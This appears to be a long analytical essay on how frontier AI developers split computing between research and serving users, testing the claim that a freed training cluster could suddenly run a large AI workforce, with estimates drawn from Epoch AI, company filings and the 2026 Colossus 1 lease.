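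There isn't a usable split between research and serving for Google DeepMind. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research weakly suggests that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for research, which would leave about 600,000 of the median estimate for serving. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing. On Epoch AI's figures, that would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, leaving almost nothing to serve Gemini to users. Epoch AI notes that this estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

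Meta's total is uncertain for a similar reason, since the company also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that between 33% and 80% of the total went to Meta's frontier lab, and that share would still need to be divided between research and serving.

### What 2026 adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. The compute figures reported from it are totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that $5.6 billion of this was spent in the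 second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion. Sacra puts the third-quarter figure at $9.863 billion and warns that it covers more than serving customers.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how the total divides. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. If serving still cost 60% of revenue, as it reportedly did in 2025, it would have cost $9.8 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. So serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue, and the size of the serving share depends on how much cheaper:

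- With a gross margin of 60%, serving would have cost $6.5 billion, or 73% of compute.
- With a gross margin of about 73%, serving and research would have been equal.
- With a gross margin of 78%, serving would still have had the 40% it had in 2025.

These shares are too high if the cost of providing the service included anything besides computing. Still, the gross margin would have had to almost double in a year for the inference share to stay the same. Inference more likely took a larger share in 2026 than in 2025, and may well have taken more than half.

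OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI doesn't break that down between serving users and other uses. If half still went to serving, and the number of chips tripled along with the spending, OpenAI would end the year with about 2.6 million H100-equivalents serving users. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, about fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

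### "Most compute goes to inference"

For frontier developers up to 2025, the figures above don't support the common claim that AI companies use most of their computing to run models. If that claim held, any training cluster would be small compared with the fleet. The claim may be true of other things people have in mind.

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of about 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If half of the five developers' chips were doing research, those chips made up less than a fifth of the world's supply. Much of the rest belonged to businesses that mainly run models, including those that serve freely downloadable models or recommend videos or advertisements. These businesses also train models, so the world's inference share is unknown, but it could easily be above half.

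Older figures from Google and Meta are consistent with this. Google reported in 2022 that inference used about three fifths of its machine learning energy, and Meta's researchers put inference at about 70% of the company's AI power capacity in 2021. These figures come from a different business, though. Both companies were then running recommendation systems for billions of people, and neither was serving a chatbot on anything like today's scale.

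The statement is also true if "training" means only the final training run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, a tenth of what it spent on research compute, and it spent more than three times as much on inference. But a comparison with the final run covers only one cluster. Planned Obsolescence's claim about an AI lab's workforce could cover every chip the lab has, so the relevant figure is all research compute. If a lab's chips were split evenly between research and serving users, switching every research chip to serving would double the number of AI workers.

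Customers can also buy AI labor from a developer's competitors, so their baseline is larger than one company's fleet. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google alone reports 1.2 billion a second. These totals probably include the text that models read as well as what they write. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, providers generate about 17 trillion tokens a day, enough for 2 million to 21 million workers by the METR conversion. Many of those tokens go into search summaries and casual chat, so the work actually done is equivalent to that of fewer people.

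A freed cluster is better compared with the chips already serving users than with the tokens those chips write. Running Kimi K2.6, 100,000 modern chips could write 15 trillion tokens a day, close to the 17 trillion that all providers write. This doesn't show that a single freed cluster could double the world's AI labor, because the first figure assumes full load and the second is actual traffic. By the same calculation, the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write about 30 times as much as all providers do. Many of those chips were doing other jobs, running larger models or waiting for users. A developer with serving chips waiting for users can already run more workers without freeing anything.

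### Why the two shares stay close

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil gives a theoretical reason to expect training and inference to use similar amounts of computing. The argument starts from an apparent coincidence. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating one. A year of inference therefore used about as much computing as training a model.

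Erdil's explanation is that developers can get the same performance by using more compute for either training or inference. They can train a small model on far more text than usual, so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run. Or they can train a weaker model, have it make many attempts at each task, and keep the best. Suppose ten times as much training compute lets a developer cut inference compute to a tenth. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and serve its users equally well, for a total of 20 instead of 101. With this tradeoff, any developer far from an even split is wasting money on compute it doesn't need.

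The exchange rate needn't be one for one. Say that increasing training by b orders of magnitude (factors of ten) saves a orders of magnitude of inference. If the developer currently spends T on training and I on inference, it can multiply T by xᵇ and divide I by xᵃ without changing performance, for any x near 1. The total is then

T·xᵇ + I·x⁻ᵃ

If T and I are already the cheapest combination, moving x slightly away from 1 in either direction can't reduce the total. Its slope at x = 1 must therefore be zero:

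bT − aI = 0, which gives T ÷ (T + I) = a ÷ (a + b)

A small change that raises training cost by b% lowers inference cost by a%, and total cost is lowest when the extra training cost equals the inference saving.

In Erdil's worked example, the compute budget is 300 zettaFLOP and each extra order of magnitude of training saves two of inference, so b = 1 and a = 2. An equal split gives 150 to each. Raising training by a tenth of an order of magnitude takes it to 189 and lowers inference by two tenths, to 95. The total drops to about 283, so the equal split used more compute than necessary. The formula gives training two thirds of the budget, or 200, and inference 100. Making the same change from there raises the total to 252 + 63, or about 315. Lowering training by a tenth of an order of magnitude instead raises the total to about 317.

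A ten-to-one split would require a to be more than ten times b or less than a tenth of it. The evidence is far from either extreme. Erdil cites a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of how far different techniques can trade training compute against inference compute. Training on extra text can use up to 1.2 orders of magnitude more training to save 0.7 of inference, which gives training 37% of the total under the formula. Making many attempts at tasks whose answers are easy to check can replace 3 orders of magnitude of training with 6 of inference, which gives training 67%. Ord's rule of thumb, that ten times the inference is worth five times the pre-training, gives training 59%. The survey measured how far each technique can go, not the exchange rate where developers actually operate, so these percentages are only a guide.

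The result has several limits, and they matter more for a freed cluster than for Erdil's original question.

The trade-off holds only over a limited range. Erdil thinks that if the conclusion fails, the most likely reason is that developers have run out of ways to save on inference. A developer with enormous demand might have cut the compute needed to run its models as far as it knows how and still spend most of its compute on serving. If Anthropic's serving share did pass half in 2026, this could be one reason.

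The model also assumes that developers know future demand. But they have to choose how heavily to train an AI model before they find out how many people want it, so they may end up with more or less inference than they planned.

The theory doesn't include experiments. T is the compute used to train the model that users get, which was about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. So the close match between all research compute and inference compute in 2025 doesn't confirm the theory. One could argue that experiments belong in T because they also improve models without increasing the compute needed to run them, but the survey's exchange rates wouldn't then apply, because nobody measured them for experiments.

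Finally, the formula uses totals over a model's lifetime, but the overhang depends on how many chips are in use on one day. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days and serves it for a year, using the same total amount of computing for each. On the day training ends, the training cluster has about 3.7 times as many chips as the model will need, on average, for serving.

A large developer serves several models while training the next, which smooths out much of this, but growth also raises research's share of chips, because today's research is for models that will serve a larger market later. Suppose a developer's computing quadruples every year, and research comes half a year before the serving it makes possible. If the developer uses equal amounts of computing for research and serving over a model's lifetime, it will have twice as many chips on research as on serving at any given moment.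 That may be part of why research had the larger share at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2025.

### Better workers as well as more of them

A supporter of the freed-cluster claim could reply that counting chips misses half of the effect, because a larger training run also makes each worker better. Epoch AI modeled this in a 2025 article on the advantage of training a model once and deploying many copies. Epoch AI assumed that running twice as many copies produces twice the output, and that a developer can divide training compute by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying inference compute by xᶜ. The second assumption is Erdil's trade-off, with c equal to a ÷ b.

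Taking x equal to T reduces training to a single unit and multiplies inference by Tᶜ. Output therefore depends only on that product:

output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. In its example, a developer starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling either one alone doubles output, while doubling both takes twice the compute and produces four times the output. With the exchange rate for training on extra text, c would be about 0.6 and doubling both would triple output. With c at 2, as in Erdil's worked example, output would rise eightfold.

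The formula measures output of a fixed quality, such as lines of code that meet a given standard, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that larger models need more computation per token. A larger model may write fewer tokens on the same chips and still finish more work, because it fails less often or because the developer uses it to teach a smaller model that costs less to run.

In this model, a developer that divides a fixed amount of compute to maximize output gives training a share of c ÷ (1 + c), which is Erdil's formula again. When c is 1, the split between training and inference is even, and each doubling of the company's compute still quadruples what it can produce. An even split is therefore not evidence against AI labor growing very quickly from one generation of models to the next.

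It does affect how much of that growth a freed cluster can cause. When a training run ends, T is fixed, and the chips it releases can only raise I. Suppose the new model took twice the training compute of the old one and c is 1. Loading it onto the inference fleet doubles the fleet's output, even if the training cluster goes straight to another job. Adding a cluster half the size of the fleet would raise output by another 50%. The gain from Tᶜ can arrive just as suddenly as a freed cluster, but it comes from updating the software on chips that were already serving users.

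The trade-off that produces these gains works only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns still increase despite this limit, provided that T and I grow together and their ratio stays within that range. Returns can't keep increasing forever, because every piece of work needs some minimum amount of computing. Producing more also tends to lower the price of the output, so four times the work may be worth less than four times as much.

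The range matters most for new abilities. If the old model couldn't do a job however much inference it ran, the formula can't express the new model as a number of old ones. A company's first AI workers in that job would all be additions. Their number on the first day would depend on how many serving chips the developer moved over from existing customers and whether it also used the training cluster to run the new model.

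## Check whether the training cluster is really freed

AI developers usually have more research to do when a final training run ends. Denain and Wu list some of it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that a model writes), tests of ideas for the next run, and models that the company never releases. Developers also use chips to evaluate the finished model and for post-training, the later stages of training. If a developer uses the cluster to serve more copies of the model instead, it has to postpone some of this work and loses whatever that work was worth, even if it spends nothing extra on chips.

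### What else the chips could do

Research teams at OpenAI were competing for chips well before the current models. Fortune (2024) reported that the company set compute budgets in quarterly meetings and that researchers could request "flex" compute between meetings. Managers routinely turned down these requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (Kim), Brockman said that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about how to divide it.

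A smaller final training run doesn't seem to leave chips idle either. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI says OpenAI would have needed more experiments to scale up post-training further, and didn't have the compute or the time to run them.

A developer gains by moving a chip from research to serving only if an extra hour of serving is worth more than an extra hour of research. Suppose a chip would earn $5 an hour from serving, and the next experiment in the queue is worth $8 per chip-hour. The chip should go to the experiment, even if it costs only $2 an hour to rent and serving would be quite profitable. Once every experiment worth more than $5 per chip-hour has its chips, the rest should go to serving. Research is much harder to value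 than serving because most of its value comes from later models.

This switch does become less disruptive when a run ends. Taking chips from an unfinished run delays the new model, so those are probably the most disruptive chips in the company to move. After the run, moving them displaces only the next experiments in the queue.

People disagree about how easily chips move between research and deployment. A contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk described the two as competing directly for chips, and wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that top labs set each research team's compute budget in advance, and that the teams queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy nearly all the time.

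Management can override those budgets. When OpenAI's new image generator went viral in March 2025, the company didn't have enough compute to keep up, so it moved some from research to deployment. Brockman, quoted by Gizmodo, called this "sacrificing the future for the present". In his account, the company moved the chips because demand had surged, not because a training run had ended. The change doesn't seem to have been permanent. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Chen was rejecting a claim that OpenAI had sidelined such research, so he had a reason to make its share sound large.

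### How many chips a final run occupies

Final runs take up a small part of research compute over a year. Denain and Wu compared three developers:

| Developer | Research spending from | Final runs' share of research compute | Share of research chips, if it all fell in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | 38% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | 90% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | 49% |

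For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the published accounts and estimated what it cost to train each released model:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × fraction of it achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3 and that chips reach 15 to 35% of their top speed during pre-training. They assumed a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, because it involves so much running of the model, but their article gives two different ranges, 5 to 20% and 1 to 10%. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values for these inputs. They matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for research months before a release.

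The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share could be too high, because its research figure covers only fees to outside computing providers, not its own hardware. The OpenAI figure depends on Epoch AI's estimates of what OpenAI's models cost to train.

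All three are shares of a year's spending. To find how many chips a run occupies, one has to allow for how long it lasts:

share of research chips = share of the year's research compute × (365 ÷ days in the run)

A run that uses 9.6% of the year's compute in three months occupies about 38% of the research chips while it lasts. If the same run took 165 days, it would occupy 21%.

This calculation assumes that the number of chips stays the same all year, but OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024. If its research compute had grown steadily at that rate, a run in the first three months would have needed about 70% of the research chips available at the time, and one in the last three months only about 25%. The calculation also treats the 9.6% as a single run, when it covers everything OpenAI released over about a year. That makes 38% too high for OpenAI, and 90% is certainly too high for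 MiniMax, which trained several models.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, which suggests about 200,000 in the middle of 2024. If about three quarters of those were used for research, in line with that year's spending, the run occupied between a quarter and two thirds of OpenAI's research chips.

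At the end of 2025, 38% of OpenAI's research chips would have been about 330,000 H100-equivalents. More recent runs may take a smaller share. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips. If each was worth 2.5 H100s, the run used about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That ratio is about right for the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200. If OpenAI's computing tripled over 2026 and half of it still went to research, Astra's run occupied about a fifth of the research chips.

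In most of these estimates, the majority of research chips are running experiments rather than the final training run. A developer can interrupt those experiments at any time if serving becomes valuable enough.

### An idle machine or a spent budget

A reader of Karnofsky's 2022 post asked what happens to the computer once training is over. The developer may have a supercomputer that would otherwise sit idle. Or it may rent servers for training and then have to rent more to run the model, in which case it could spend its whole budget on training and be unable to run any copies.

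Karnofsky replied that a developer with twice the resources needed for training could run a huge number of copies. He accepted that training the first such model might use up everything its developer had. But he argued that if people had put that much money into a speculative project, at least as much again would probably be available once it had worked. And as computing became more efficient, someone would soon have twice what the training took.

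Another commenter supposed that the developer had spent 99% of its budget on training, leaving about 1% as much computing to run the model as it had used to train it. On Karnofsky's assumptions, that would still be enough to run about three million copies for a year. If the model needed as much computing to run as GPT-5 and the training run used 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be enough for only 800 to 50,000 worker-years.

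Karnofsky's reply makes a different claim from his original post, though one that is easier to defend. The post assumed the developer would reuse the computing power that created the model, whereas the reply requires a second budget of the same size. The developer therefore couldn't deploy the AI workforce until it had the money and the chips, which could be well after training ends.

Today's contracts make the reader's second case less likely, at least for the largest developers, because these companies keep paying for their chips after a training run ends. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised cloud providers no matter how much its customers use, according to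 *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). One deal commits it to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity "to train and run Claude". Because the same contract covers both uses, Anthropic doesn't need a second budget to move chips from training to running Claude.

But this doesn't make the chips idle, as in the reader's first case. The developer pays the same rent whether the chips are used for serving or research, so the rent doesn't affect the choice between them. The developer still has to compare the value of serving with the value of the research it would give up.

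Some contracts are much less secure. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The notice period is about as long as a short training run. The deal also shows another use for a developer's chips, since SpaceX was renting capacity to a competitor while training Grok 5 on its newer cluster.

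Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending by Sacra's figure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this compute costs significantly more than Anthropic's multi-year deals and that the company plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. The higher price gives a rough idea of what research is worth to the company. If Anthropic had many chips doing research worth less than the short-term rent, it could have moved those chips to other work and rented fewer. The estimate is rough because chips aren't all interchangeable.

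The option to rent chips at short notice also means a developer can expand its AI workforce without giving up research worth more than the rent. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five largest developers at the end of 2025, though most of it was presumably already in use.

Some evidence also supports Karnofsky's guess that more money would follow. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centers and their chips. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. If they will lend that much to a company whose models can do only some jobs, they would probably lend to one whose model could do most jobs. But data centers take time to build, so new money would first have to go toward renting existing chips.

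### When training doesn't stop

The freed-cluster claim also assumes that there is a day when training ends. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes instead that training is continuous:

dC/dt = D(t)

C is the size of the largest training run so far, and D(t) is the rate at which developers are adding compute to it. In this model, D(t) would have to fall suddenly for a training cluster to come free.

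One of *GATE*'s two reasons for the assumption is that training budgets grow very fast. The most recent additions make up most of the total, so it hardly matters whether developers add compute smoothly or in separate runs. With fivefold growth a year, 80% of the total comes from the last year and a third from the last three months. This is a good reason to ignore the timing of runs in a long-term economic forecast, but a sudden deployment of AI labor depends on that timing.

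The other, more relevant reason is that modern training has many stages, including pre-training, synthetic data generation, reinforcement learning and updates after release. Developers can deploy a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, while they continue training it. The new version then runs on the chips that were running the old one, and the training cluster stays in use for training.

OpenAI's releases in 2024 roughly followed this pattern. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3, took 1 to 30% as much training compute as the models they were built on, presumably GPT-4o and its smaller version. OpenAI had been serving GPT-4o for months before it released the reasoning models, so their new abilities came from further training of a model already in use.

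Large training runs still end, but their chips may come free before the model is ready to deploy. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. A developer that needed far fewer chips for post-training could use most of the cluster for other work during that stage. Post-training has grown since then, so more of the cluster may now stay in use until the model is ready.

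Continuous training doesn't prevent a sudden deployment. A developer could pause training as soon as a checkpoint was good enough and use the whole cluster to run it. But it would give up a better model later, so the same comparison between research and serving applies.

### Whether a human-level model would change the priorities

Defenders of the freed-cluster claim can reply that all this evidence comes from models that could do only part of a person's job. An hour of serving a human-level model would be much more valuable, so past decisions are weak evidence of what a developer would do with one.

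By caseymilkweed's estimate, one H100 does about two hours of expert software work per hour. The chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, but at an engineer's pay of $50 to $100 an hour, its work would be worth $100 to $200. If a developer could sell all its chip time near that price, for any job done at a computer, few experiments would be worth continuing.

But that estimate is for a model that already exists. In 2025, AI models could already do some software work for far less than an engineer's pay, yet OpenAI still used about half its compute for research. A human-level model could do many more kinds of work, but competition could still push its price well below human pay. If the model also needed very long reasoning, as Ord expects of the first such systems, the developer might make more money by using the cluster to train a version that is cheaper to run.

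Anthropic's results are a partial test of the reply. Kahn reports that its revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the cost of serving its customers rose 135%, to $2.4 billion. Each dollar spent on serving therefore brought in almost $7 of revenue, up from a little over $1. Yet Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving took less than a third of the company's compute spending, compared with about 40% in 2025. Given the revenue growth, one might have expected Anthropic to move chips from research to serving, making that share larger.

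These are averages, though, and the decision depends on what one more hour of serving would earn. If Anthropic already had enough chips to serve all its customers, adding more would have earned almost nothing, however profitable the existing ones were. So its results show that having more valuable models doesn't automatically lead a company to move chips from research to serving, but we can't infer from them what Anthropic would do if it had a human-level model and millions of customers waiting.

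The defenders are right that past spending can't settle this. But if a model made serving that valuable, the timing of deployment would also depend less on when training ends. The developer would have reason to take chips from its experiments as well as from the finished run, and to start serving as soon as a checkpoint could do the work. A human-level model might also make research more valuable by doing much of it. The developer could then use the cluster to run a large workforce without offering any of it to customers.

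## Check whether training hardware can serve the model

Chips that can train a model can almost always run it, because training is usually more demanding than serving. But a developer that serves the new model on its training cluster may get less work out of the chips than it would from hardware meant for serving.

### How the two jobs use a cluster

During each step of a training run, the software divides a batch of text among the chips. Each chip computes how the parameters should change to suit its share of the text. The chips then combine their results, update the parameters and start the next step together. No chip can continue until the slowest has finished, so a developer wants identical chips with very fast links between them, and also wants many of them in one place. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have built training clusters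 with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Serving needs much less coordination than training because customers' requests are independent of each other. The developer can divide the cluster into small groups of chips, load the model onto each group and send each request to a group with spare capacity. If one group fails, the others keep running.

The chips handle a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they read the prompt. They can process all its tokens at once, so they use each parameter they fetch from memory for many calculations, and their arithmetic speed sets the limit. In the second, called decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

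Some developers use separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek does this, with 4 servers in each prompt group and 18 in each answer group. At eight chips per server, the groups have 32 and 144 chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips could hold about 570 such pairs, and each pair could run without waiting for the others.

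The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built a similar system with 96 H100s. According to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), each eight-chip server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. Writing a token therefore took more than twice as much chip time as reading one.

DeepSeek uses such large groups for writing because of how it designs its models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, it selects a few blocks of parameters, known as experts, from a much larger set. With the experts spread over 144 chips, each chip can hold a few of them and apply them to tokens from many conversations. But data then has to travel between servers for every token, so at least within each group,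 serving also needs the kind of fast links that a training cluster already has.

### What could block the switch

The most serious obstacle is missing software. A model runs fast only when engineers have written code that suits both its design and the chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured how fast DeepSeek's V4 model ran on several kinds of chip after its release. On AMD's chips it was very slow at first, and engineers sped it up more than 100-fold in 26 days. A cluster running at a hundredth of its potential is practically useless, so a developer in that position would have to wait weeks for faster code.

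Porting is unlikely to be a problem for the developer of a new model, because it has been running the model on the training chips for months. It is more of a problem when a cluster switches to another company's model, or when a developer trains on one kind of chip and serves on another. Some companies have already done much of this work. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

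Once a model runs reasonably well, further software improvements bring much smaller gains. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that one set of changes to its serving software reduced costs by 20% and another raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. A cluster without such improvements could run fewer AI workers, but still a great many.

A cluster's location rules out some customers. Anthropic says that businesses in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need to keep their data in their own region, and its deal with Amazon includes extra inference capacity in Asia and Europe for this reason. A training cluster in Tennessee can't serve such customers in Asia or Europe, but it can serve most others because distance adds little delay. A round trip across the United States through optical fiber takes about 40 milliseconds, and a customer waits for it once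 per reply rather than once per token.

Memory is rarely an obstacle. Training commonly takes more than ten bytes per parameter, because the chips usually store the parameter, its latest proposed change and several running averages. Running Kimi K2.6 takes half a byte per parameter, which leaves room for the records of conversations. If long conversations fill that space, the developer can run fewer at once or move some records to slower memory. Either choice reduces the cluster's output but doesn't stop it.

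Small batches, meaning few conversations processed at a time, have a similar effect because they raise the cost of each token. A developer running AI workers for its own research can fill large batches itself, as long as it doesn't need each worker to be very fast.

Some chips also serve models better than others. OpenAI has designed its first chip for inference, Jalapeño, and says that agents which respond quickly to users need different infrastructure from frontier training. If such chips can serve a model for much less, serving it on a training cluster becomes relatively expensive. But it can still make sense to use training chips for serving if they are more valuable there than in research.

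Most of these differences affect only how many workers a developer can run when it serves its own new model on the chips that trained it. However, the developer can't use those chips for customers who need their data kept elsewhere, and it can't use them for serving at all if its serving software doesn't work on them.

### Training already includes a lot of serving

Reinforcement learning makes the switch easier still. To learn from its attempts at tasks, the model first has to make them, so the cluster must read prompts and write answers much as it would for customers. The developer's software repeats a cycle:

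1. The model makes many attempts at each task, using its current parameters.
2. Another program scores the attempts.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.
4. The software copies the new parameters to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

A developer with a freed cluster would do something close to the last step, loading a new version of the model onto chips that are ready to run it. By the end of training, the developer has done this many times. Training and serving also use some of the same software. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang could serve DeepSeek-V4 on the day it came out and, together with a program called Miles, train it by reinforcement learning.

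By a rough calculation, about half of a cluster might be generating attempts at any moment. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so if the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But chips are less efficient at writing. If they reach 10% of their rated speed when writing and 30% when learning, the two jobs take equal amounts of chip time. The share of the cluster generating attempts is higher if the developer discards some without training on them. In a run that consists mostly of pre-training, however, much of the cluster may never have generated attempts.

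Generating attempts during training is easier than serving the public because nobody is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use very large batches and tolerate interruptions. Serving customers also requires accounts, protection against misuse and backup when something fails. A large developer has these systems for its existing fleet and would have to extend them to the freed chips. It could do without most of them if it wanted the AI workers for its own research.

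### Separate fleets and shared ones

OpenAI's inference chip and Anthropic's regional capacity suggest that developers plan to serve some users from hardware they will never use to train a frontier model. But developers also use the same chips for both training and serving, sometimes switching between them on a daily schedule.

DeepSeek has described in the most detail how it divides its servers between serving and training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), it runs its models on all its servers during the day, when usage is high, and moves some of the servers to research and training at night. It serves the models on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and uses the same number formats as in training.

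Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, or 1,800 chips, for this service. It had trained the same models on 2,048 H800s, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, so the serving fleet was nearly as large as the training cluster. A company can evidently move chips between training and serving every day, at least at this scale. OpenAI used about 50 times as many chips to train GPT-6 Astra.

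Daily sharing shows that the hardware can switch quickly, but a developer that already borrows research chips at busy times has less capacity to add when a training run ends. If "all" DeepSeek's servers included those it used for training, its daytime workforce was already as large as its hardware allowed.

Anthropic may do something similar. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported, citing one source, that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. This would make sense if Anthropic used the same chips to serve customers during the day and to train models when demand fell. But Axios doesn't report whether the chips are shared, and Anthropic could have other reasons to avoid peak hours, such as the price of computing.

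In March 2025, OpenAI moved research chips to its image generator as an emergency measure. Sam Altman said the surge in demand forced the company to do "a lot of unnatural things", which included slowing down some features, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. OpenAI presumably expected the switch to take much less than a few months, or it would have come too late to help. The slowdowns suggest that the borrowed chips weren't enough.

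### The lease of Colossus 1

The largest known case of a training cluster moving to serving is Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) wrote in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the company built it in 122 days. In September 2025 they described it as the largest fully operational cluster, excluding Google's, that could work as a single machine. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Colossus 1* that it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version with more memory) and 30,000 newer chips, together equivalent to 276,000 H100s.

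SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the combined company's AI division, SpaceXAI, moved its training from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, a newer cluster nearby. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1. It expected access to more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts "within the month". The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying users of Claude Code, its coding agent. It also stopped lowering Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak hours and let businesses send more requests to its Opus models.

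The new limits took effect before Anthropic had the whole cluster, so they aren't evidence that Colossus 1 could serve Claude overnight. Anthropic also credited its other recent computing deals. It may have been holding some existing capacity in reserve that it could safely use once more was on the way.

It isn't clear when Claude first ran on the cluster. Epoch AI assumes, based on the promised timetable, that Anthropic was using it by June 1. In the filing quoted by Willison, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity was "ramping". Full delivery therefore probably took between a few weeks and two months.

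The companies soon expanded the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in successive documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Capacity | Monthly price | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | Colossus 1, over 220,000 chips | Not given | Not given |
| May 20 | SpaceX's S-1 | Some of Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion until May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
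| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 chips at both sites | $1.25 billion until May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| October 26 | Anthropic's S-1 | Not given | About $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December | 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 |

The June price was about $5.30 an hour per chip. If the roughly 100,000 chips beyond Colossus 1 were GB200s, that was about $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour, slightly above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI's researchers assumed for training. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have received a large discount for taking over another company's training cluster. But chips were scarce, so Anthropic might have paid this much even for hardware that didn't perfectly suit its needs.

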